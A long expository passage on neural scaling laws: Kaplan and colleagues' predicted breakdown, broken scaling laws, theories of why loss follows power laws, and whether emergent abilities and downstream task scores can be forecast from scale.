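Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own scaling laws would fail, although they had seen no bend in the curve. They found that their laws for compute and for data conflict if most new compute goes to larger models, as they advised. They estimated that the amount of text should grow as N^0.74, where N is model size, to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of a limited dataset). Their best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so the text should grow as about C^0.54.

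"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a recipe for efficient training in which the amount of text grows only as C^0.26, where C is training compute, even if a model sees each token only once. The supply of text would therefore fall further and further behind what the models need. With so little text, the data law limits the fall in loss to about C^(−0.03), which is slower than the C^(−0.05) predicted by the compute law.

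Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. Solving their two equations with the printed constants gives nearer 100,000 petaflop/s-days, at the edge of the error they allowed for, presumably because those constants are rounded. They also conjectured that the crossing might be the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats an estimate of the entropy of language. Chinchilla's published floor of 1.69 is close, but it comes from different text split into different tokens, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

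Developers have since trained models with far more compute than that. Llama 3's flagship used about 44 times as much, and GPT-4 used roughly 25 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's loss matched a forecast from much smaller runs. On OpenAI's evidence, then, there was no general breakdown at the crossing.

But this didn't really test the prediction, because developers had begun training on much more text than it assumed. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives about 1.2 trillion tokens at Llama 3's compute, and Meta used 15.6 trillion. If text grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^(−0.048). That is almost as fast as the compute law predicts, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

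Megatron-Turing NLG came much closer to a test. It used almost exactly the predicted compute and was trained on as little text as the old recipe implied. Chinchilla used about a third less compute and slightly outscored it at predicting the last word of a passage, 77.4% to 76.6%. This result would be expected if models built the old way were running short of data, but it can't show that the loss had left Kaplan and colleagues' curve, because the two models also differed in their training text and other details.

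Kaplan and colleagues were right that part of their set of laws had to fail, and the part that failed was the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They could see the problem without any runs near the crossing because they had two laws to compare, a check that isn't available to someone who fits only one smooth curve.

### Can any method foresee a break?

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows the slope to change. It joins several power laws smoothly, each covering part of the range. With a single break, it can be written as

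$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}\,[1+(x/d)^{1/f}]^{cf}}$$

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the resource, and a is the floor. The curve starts with slope c_0. The slope changes by c around the break at x = d, and f sets how gradual the change is. Without the square bracket, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. Each further break adds another bracketed factor to the denominator, with its own c, d and f.

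A curve with enough breaks can fit almost any data, so Caballero and colleagues judged theirs by how well it extrapolated. On the benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released, it gave the best predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The best rival formula did so on 14% and 10%. In some other tests of task performance, it extrapolated accurately to scales more than 100,000 times larger than any in the fit. It could also fit cases where performance gets worse before it improves, which an ordinary power law cannot do.

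The broken law helped much less with language modelling loss. It was the most accurate on three of the benchmark's five language modelling curves. Its errors were between 0.04% and 0.1%, but an ordinary power law with a floor already had errors of only 0.03% to 0.17%, so the extra constants could improve accuracy only slightly over that range.

Even the flexible formula cannot describe a break that does not show up in the data. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, varying the number of training examples, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when they included results from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. Few developers could afford to repeat a large language model run even ten times, so they can't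 average over as many runs.

A break in the curve has little effect on runs far below it. In the formula, it changes their reducible loss by a fraction of about c·f·(x/d)^(1/f). Suppose the slope changes by 0.1 (c = 0.1) and the largest run is a factor of ten short of the break (x/d = 0.1). A gradual change (f = 1) alters that run's reducible loss by about 1%. For a model with Chinchilla's reducible loss, that is 0.002 nats, or about a tenth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs. A sharper change (f = 0.2) alters the reducible loss by only 0.00002%, which no realistic experiment could detect. Small changes in the fitted floor and exponents could also hide the effect of a gradual break.

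A mathematical method can't recover information that the runs don't contain. Other evidence might still reveal an approaching break. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that two laws conflicted, and a developer may know that it is about to run out of new text. Otherwise, the best available check is to train models at scales left out of the fit and measure how far their results fall from the curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends doing this, with repeated runs, before using a fit to commit a larger budget. If the errors drift steadily in one direction as models grow, the slope or the floor has probably changed. The bend has already begun by then, but the developer can detect it with a run that costs a small fraction of the planned one.

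## Does theory explain why the curves are power laws?

Scaling laws would be much safer to extrapolate if researchers understood them as well as engineers understand springs. An engineer can predict how far a spring will stretch under an untested weight because she knows why metal is elastic and at what load it stops being elastic. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) described the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood, and researchers have since proposed more explanations without settling on one. The theories start from different assumptions and differ on what sets the exponent and where the law should end.

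### Cutting up a surface

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space with a million dimensions, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways than that. Researchers call the lower-dimensional surface on which such data lie the data manifold. For a language model, its dimension, d, is roughly the number of independent features of a passage that matter for predicting the next token. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a larger model divides this surface into smaller regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Their derivation goes as follows:

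1. Take a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into small cubes with sides of length s. There are s^(−d) of them. If the model spends about one parameter on each, then N = s^(−d).
2. Suppose the right answer varies smoothly and the model gives one constant answer per small cube. The answer is then off by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², which is N^(−2/d).
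3. Many neural networks fit sloping pieces instead of constant ones. A sloping piece misses a smooth curve by only about s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).
4. The loss used for language behaves like a squared error when the predicted probabilities are nearly right, so the reducible loss also falls as N^(−4/d).

Halving the width of the regions divides the reducible loss by 16 and requires 2^d times as many parameters. That is 4 times as many when d is 2 and 4,096 times as many when d is 12.

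Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. The typical distance from a new case to the nearest training example falls as D^(−1/d), which again leads to an exponent of about 4/d. They could prove only a weaker upper bound on the loss, but they expect 4/d to hold in typical cases. They also showed that some exponents don't depend on the data. If the amount of data is fixed and the model becomes extremely wide, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/width for any dataset. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls an exponent of 1 "trivial" for this reason. In the simple models it analyses, only the resource in short supply has an exponent that depends on the data.

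Sharma and Kaplan tested their prediction on artificial tasks, in which small networks learned to imitate a randomly generated network with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained networks, and found that the exponent was close to 4/d. Two less obvious predictions also held. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to the power p, the exponent became 2p/d. When a task consisted of separate parts, the exponent depended on the part with the most dimensions, not on the total. These are good tests because a theory designed only to produce power laws would be unlikely to predict these results correctly.

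The results on real data are weaker. Sharma and Kaplan found a good match for a simple image classifier, but Bahri and colleagues call the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. For language, the exponent of 0.076 from the original scaling study implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This doesn't contradict the theory, which allows the loss to fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the data have a simple structure, though Sharma and Kaplan say an exact match would have been more exciting. Their method of measuring d is unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave a d of about 7 when they used tokens from a single passage.

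The mismatch is larger with the Chinchilla formula. The theory is about reducible loss, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit with no term for irreducible loss. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, which applies to reducible loss, implies a d of about 12.

Other researchers have used the theory in reverse to calculate the dimension from a fitted exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits an exponent of 0.54 for data and concludes that the manifold has at least about 7.4 dimensions. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives an exponent of 2/d, which would halve all these dimensions, and treats its estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Every exponent corresponds to some dimension, so calculating the dimension this way can't test the theory. Sharma and Kaplan warned that their theory would be tautological for real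 data without an independent measurement of d.

According to Sharma and Kaplan, the power law ends when the loss reaches the entropy of the data, unless the model runs short of data first. They expect the logarithm of the largest model size that follows the law to be proportional to d, so doubling d would square that size. This would explain why smooth scaling lasts so long in language, but predicting where it ends requires reliable values for both d and the constant of proportionality.

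They also mention a more worrying possibility, that the manifold is shaped like a pancake. Small models would capture only its wide directions. A very large model would also have to divide up its thickness, which adds dimensions and slows further progress. If this raised d from 12 to 24, the exponent would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, and the results of smaller models would not have revealed the extra dimensions.

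### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this theory, a language model either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The frequency with which skills are needed is assumed to follow a power law, similar to Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

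Suppose no token requires more than one skill, and the share of tokens requiring the skill ranked k is proportional to 1/k². Then 61% of tokens require the top skill, 15% the second and 7% the third. If a missing skill adds 2 nats to the loss on each token that requires it, the average loss above the floor is as follows.

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Loss above the floor (nats) |
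|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.116 |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.0012 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the reducible loss to about a tenth, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. In general, if the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the reducible loss after learning n skills falls as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

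The exponent for data is smaller, because rare skills need a lot of text. Suppose a model must see a skill used a certain number of times to learn it. In the example, the skill ranked 1,000 is 100 times rarer than the skill ranked 100, so a developer needs 100 times as much text to learn ten times as many skills. The exponent for data is therefore 1/2 here, and α/(α+1) in general.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set with α = 0.4. Their networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The predicted exponents were only roughly right. For training time, the theory predicted 0.29, but they measured 0.45.

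In the Pythia suite of language models, Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of 0.083 for model size, after leaving out the largest of the seven models because it didn't fit the trend. Their theory then predicts that the frequencies of the skills fall with a slope of −1.08. To check this, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters of the smallest model mattered for predicting them, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as agreement. But on the artificial problem, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

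This measurement is too imprecise to help with extrapolation. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 is consistent with an exponent anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. After a 1,000-fold increase in model size, 76% of the reducible loss would remain at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

The predicted link between the two exponents is easier to test. For Chinchilla's model-size exponent of 0.34, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their theory than to theories in which the two are equal. But a later refit by Epoch AI raised the data exponent to 0.37, above the model-size exponent of 0.35. Under the theory, the data exponent must be the lower of the two, so the refitted values appear to contradict it.

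Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. For most tokens, the loss improved gradually over several model sizes, which they could explain only by supposing that those tokens depend on many skills. Still, the idea applies outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law, and uses the same theory to relate that to scaling.

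### What happens when the structure runs out?

The derivation from skills assumes that the list of skills is endless. If the list in the example stopped at 1,200, the reducible loss of a model that had learned 100 skills would be only 8% lower than with an endless list, a difference that would be easy to miss. For a model that had learned 1,000 skills, it would be 83% lower. The curve would look like an ordinary power law for a long stretch, then drop to the irreducible loss and stay there.

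Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out this kind of ending in a simplified setting. They generated artificial data from M hidden features, whose importance fell as a power law, and trained a linear model on N random combinations of those features. They found that the loss follows a power law only while N and the number of training examples, D, are both much smaller than M. With suitable safeguards against overfitting, the loss is close to

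$$L = L_0\left[\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{D}\right)^{\alpha}-\left(\frac{1}{M}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

When the data contain no noise and the model is large enough, the loss drops very rapidly to zero as D reaches M. A scaling law can therefore end because the model has nothing left to learn. In language, this would correspond to the loss reaching the entropy of the text.

Maloney and colleagues saw no effect of a finite M in the language models of 2022 and suggested fitting their formula to larger ones to measure it. That would be difficult because the term containing M is a constant, so fitting a curve with an adjustable floor would absorb the term into the floor. The fitted floor would be too low, but the points would still lie on a straight line right up to the end. To detect M from the loss, researchers would need to know the entropy of the text from another source.

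The setting is also very simple. The model can only reweight the random features it is given, whereas a language model learns its own. Maloney and colleagues think that building new features from their input helps neural networks extend the power law, but they didn't solve a model that does this.

### Overlapping features

A language model represents each token or concept as a direction in an internal space with a number of dimensions called the model's width. The vocabulary alone may have more than 50,000 tokens, while the width is at most a few thousand, so the directions must overlap. Because of this overlap, called superposition, when the model reads one direction it also picks up a little of the others.

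Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this interference produces the scaling law. If a model packs many directions as evenly as possible into a space of width m, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m. The loss from interference depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m. This held in their small artificial models for a wide range of feature frequencies, as long as the frequencies weren't too uneven.

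When Liu and colleagues suppressed superposition, their models represented only the most common features. The exponent then depended on the feature frequencies, much as it does in the theory of separate skills. They conclude that the skills theory describes weak superposition and that real language models show strong superposition.

The theory predicts an exponent of 1 for width. Liu and colleagues measured 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of published models and calculated 0.88 ± 0.06 from the Chinchilla results. Both are close to 1 but lower by at least twice the stated uncertainty. For parameter count, the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.40, compared with the 0.35 they used for Chinchilla. This is a better quantitative result for language than either the manifold theory or the skills theory has produced, and the predicted exponent was not adjustable.

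But the theory covers only one source of loss. Models also lose accuracy in their successive layers, and Liu and colleagues have no formula for how that loss depends on the number of layers. They note that models between about 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, so they expect a different kind of scaling to become important in that range. They suggest that scaling by width is "reaching its limits" because further widening is inefficient. If they are right, exponents measured on smaller models may not apply to the largest ones.

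### Exponents from the statistics of text

In the most demanding test so far, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated data-scaling exponents from measurements of the text. Their theory is that more training text helps a model mainly by letting it use words further back to predict the next one.

The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, n, roughly as n^(−β). An estimate of that link from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D, so a model can't detect links weaker than this. The longest usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). Putting the longest usable distance in place of n gives

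$$L(D) - E \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These values predict an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141 ± 0.025. They trained models from scratch on different amounts of each dataset, and the measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the error bars over most or all of the range. Neither prediction used a constant fitted to the curve of loss against data.

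The two kinds of measurement weren't entirely separate. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the predictions of trained models, because nobody can count every possible passage of 20 or 30 tokens. Several different model designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. They fitted γ without subtracting a floor, so these exponents aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's.

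The test covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can read 100,000 or more. Cagnetta and colleagues found that links between tokens in the Wikipedia text weaken with distance at a rate that changes at around 32 tokens, and they used only the rate before that point. If their theory is right, the loss curve should also change slope once a model has enough text to learn the longer links. Even if the earlier rate continued, extending the usable distance from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 4 million times as much text.

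### What else has to go right?

All of these theories assume that training works, which is not guaranteed. Text must contain increasingly rare patterns that can still be learned. The objective must reward learning them and offer no shortcut, and the architecture must be able to represent them and pass usable signals through all its layers. The optimiser must keep making progress without becoming unstable, and the hardware and software must handle the size of the run. Loss falls smoothly only while all these conditions hold, and several become harder to meet as models grow.

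A theory based on the data could be completely correct and still not tell us whether engineers will keep avoiding training failures in larger runs. For example, a programming error might leak a little information about upcoming tokens. A small model may be unable to exploit the leak, so developers see nothing wrong, but a large model can learn to use it, and its training then collapses. Internal signals can also grow with width, so a setup that is stable in a narrow network may fail in a wide one. Developers needed new architectures, better optimisers and rules for adjusting the settings before they could scale models reliably.

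### Do rival explanations help or hurt?

Researchers have compared four of these theories with real language models. The table shows the exponent each theory predicts from something other than the loss curve, next to the exponent measured from the loss.

| Theory | What sets the exponent | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | number of dimensions | at least 0.04 for model size, if d is 90 | 0.076 |
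| Separate skills | how often text requires each skill | 0.24 for model size, give or take at least 0.2 | 0.083 |
| Superposition | geometry of overlapping directions | 1 for width | 0.91 |
| Statistics of text | how links between tokens and remaining uncertainty decay | 0.185 and 0.141 for data | agrees within error |

Some of the theories could be true together. Superposition might explain the part of the loss that depends on model size, while the statistics of text might explain the part that depends on data. But the manifold, skills and superposition theories are all explanations of the effect of model size, and they differ on what would change it. If a developer trained on text with a different distribution of skills, the exponent should change under the skills theory but usually stay the same under strong superposition.

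Having several explanations strengthens the case for the general shape, because the power law need not fail if one mechanism does. Power laws appear under many different assumptions. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one from an exponential distribution of the barriers that a network must cross while learning. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found them, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, in models trained on random walks, which need not contain any power law. This range of assumptions makes it less surprising that the shape has held so far, and somewhat more likely that it will hold for the next factor of ten.

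Theory gives much weaker support for a long projection. The theorists already knew that loss follows a power law and were unlikely to publish a theory that failed to produce one, so agreement on the shape is only weak evidence that any of the theories is right. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the loss law itself is easy to refute, since the loss could stop falling as compute grows. A theory of the law should make a riskier prediction than that, by specifying an exponent or an end point that could prove wrong. Only the superposition and text-statistics theories have predicted a specific exponent for language with useful precision, and no theory has predicted where the law will end.

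The theories differ on which way a projection is likely to be wrong. If the data manifold is much thinner in some directions than in others, the loss will start falling more slowly while it is still well above the floor. If the data contain a finite number of features, the loss will follow the curve and then stop at a floor higher than the fitted one. If depth replaces width as the limiting factor, the slope could change in either direction. At most some of these theories are right, and a developer can't tell which from a good fit to existing runs, so averaging their predictions won't settle the direction of the error.

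Researchers could make progress by measuring the causes directly. For instance, they could measure how links between tokens weaken with distance, over thousands of tokens, in a large training corpus. They could then calculate where the slope should change and publish the prediction before anyone trains a model large enough to test it. The evidence for the bend would come from the text, so this method wouldn't need training runs near the bend, as fitting a curve with an adjustable break does.

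## Does lower loss bring new abilities predictably?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that loss falls predictably with scale, but they object that no law governs when a model gains a new ability. Even a complete theory of the loss wouldn't answer that objection. The evidence mostly supports them on abilities that models don't have yet. Once models have made some progress on a task, researchers can often forecast further progress, but most forecasts with published errors extend to only about ten times the compute of the largest model in their data.

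### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on such abilities typically stay at the level of random guessing while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climb steeply. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 and LaMDA, a family of Google models, scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 and 10^23 for LaMDA. On MMLU's exam questions, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

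Even at their largest sizes, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without that change, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it did clearly better than chance. Extrapolating the earlier flat scores would have wrongly predicted continued failure, and nothing in those scores indicated when performance would improve. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still did no better than chance on dozens of the more than 200 tasks in the BIG-Bench test collection.

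The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the model's design and training. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra training on tasks phrased as instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. Better training text can also lower the scale needed. So even a correct forecast that an ability needs, say, 10^24 FLOP would probably go out of date.

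### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has one correct answer, n tokens long, and the model's loss on each of those tokens is ℓ. The model then gets each token right with probability e^(−ℓ). If errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability

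$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{n} = e^{-n\ell}.$$

If the share of tokens the model gets right rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its success rate on a 50-token answer rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. The table shows how this would look as models grow if ℓ fell as fast as the model-size term in the Chinchilla formula (exponent 0.34).

| Relative model size | Loss per token (nats) | Tokens right | Average wrong tokens out of 50 | 50-token answers entirely right |
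|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.231 | 79% | 10.3 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.105 | 90% | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 95% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.022 | 98% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 99% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about half with each row, but the share of perfect answers is too small to notice in the first two rows and then jumps. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% would most likely score zero on 100 such questions.

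Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answers were four or five digits long. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

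"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined which metrics the published claims relied on, because the researchers couldn't query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two metrics. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, its jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. These networks improved smoothly when scored on reconstruction error, but jumped when a reconstruction counted as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

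Chance may also account for some of the published jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 90,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million), and some would show abrupt jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artifacts, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

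### Does a smoother metric make abilities predictable?

New abilities are easier to predict when researchers already know the task, the right metric and the formula that converts the metric into the score they care about. OpenAI had all three when it forecast GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems from the logarithm of smaller models' pass rates. In the addition example, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to a power. For most tasks, nobody knows the formula until results from larger models show the shape of the curve.

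Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped suddenly. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were flat, so these models were improving in a way that the scores did not reflect. But the researchers could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also appear on many classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long string that one wrong token can spoil.

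Users often want the all-or-nothing score anyway, because a program with one wrong token may not run and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A developer can use the smooth metric to see that a model is improving at a task, but a customer wants to know when the model will succeed at it. Researchers also have to think of an ability before they can measure it with any metric, and Wei and colleagues note that we probably don't know every task that language models can perform from a prompt.

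Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, using accuracy and two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability assigned to the correct answer. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. If such thresholds are stable, abilities would be partly predictable from loss, because a developer could work out when a planned model would cross one. But researchers can locate a threshold only after some model has passed it.

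*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of jump by training models to do addition from many random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score (the highest loss on any single token of the answer). Whether a model of a given size acquires an ability may therefore depend partly on luck. If large language models behave the same way, even a perfect scaling law for an ability would give a developer only the odds that its largest model, which it trains once, will acquire it.

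Reviews of this literature conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) bases this conclusion on sharp transitions that researchers have seen in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples, and in models' internal representations during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

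### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice tests ought to be the easy case, since the answers are short and a model assigns a probability to every option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on twelve such benchmarks and found out where the predictability goes. A benchmark computes its score in stages:

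1. It takes the model's log probability for the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written.
2. It converts this to an ordinary probability.
3. It discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. It marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the result of each stage correlated with training compute. About 90% of the science questions in ARC Challenge had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Only about 40% did after the third stage, and the fourth stage weakened the correlations further.

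Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, the model is wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the correct answer's probability would be the same in both cases. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, presumably because they get better at recognising what an answer should look like. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

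This also limits the remedy proposed in 2023. The Brier score is continuous, but it depends on the wrong options too, and switching to it did not restore the lost correlation. The fluctuations also don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the mark. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they don't know whether anyone can do this accurately.

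### How many tasks follow a trend?

The figure of 39% from Lourie and colleagues comes from 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Lourie and colleagues looked for a simple relation between a task score y and the model's perplexity x on unseen text:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b.$$

Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks followed the predicted trend closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret.

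Even a clean trend could depend on details that seem unimportant. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared their results on ten tasks with those of an independent project, DataDecide, and the trends differed on three. For instance, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other, which gave the models more answer choices.

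The 39% does not measure the share of all abilities that scale predictably. The models were small (the largest had 6.9 billion parameters), and a task that is too hard for all of them will show no trend even if larger models would improve on it. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide but did show one in the other project, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that better methods may overcome the problem.

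Researchers at Apple have made the best case for predictability, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a curve from compute, C, straight to accuracy, Q:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, Q was first rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero. Over twelve benchmarks, the forecasts for larger models missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on science questions, and the largest was 5.6, on grade-school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula that allows a break in the trend had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points.

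The Apple team also criticises the more common approach of predicting a loss and then converting it to a score. It found that the errors from the two steps compound, and that its direct curve extrapolated better. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the two-step approach in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* because they found that the standard power laws for loss could not model task performance accurately.

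These results are compatible with Lourie and colleagues' because the Apple team worked under much easier conditions. It kept the training text and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, left out runs that scored barely above guessing, and extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude. The formula also isn't evidence that models will eventually master a task. It has no term for a ceiling below 100%, so Q approaches 100% as C grows, regardless of the data. An appendix gives a version with such a term, but a developer would have to estimate the ceiling from models that score far below it, which is the same difficulty as estimating the floor of the loss curve.

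Hu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of the 46 tasks, trained a neural network to forecast language models' scores instead of using a simple formula. The network receives a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run, together with the model's probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. An S-shaped curve relating average loss to accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true loss at every later point, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

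The network did worse with averages than with the separate token probabilities. Two models can have the same average loss but be good at predicting different tokens, so the average that scaling laws describe discards information about abilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with its 80% prediction intervals containing 77.6% of the results. But it forecasts only a fivefold increase in compute within a run that has already begun, so it can't make forecasts for a model that nobody has started training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecasts somewhat further, from early in a training run to about 18 times the compute.

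Loss is a better guide to ability when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that found models with equal loss had matching abilities even if they differed in size, architecture, training settings or how they split text into tokens. The match depended on training all the models on the same data. Developers change their data between generations of models, and would need much more of it to train with thousands of times today's compute. A relation between loss and ability measured on an old dataset may not hold for the new one.

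### Are averages over many tasks more reliable?

Average performance across many tasks usually improves more smoothly than performance on single tasks. If a hundred abilities each appear suddenly but at different scales, their average rises gradually. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that scale partly predicts performance across many tasks, but that it was unclear whether anyone could reliably predict far in advance if and when a specific capability would appear. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts were likewise far more accurate for an average of many tasks than for single ones.

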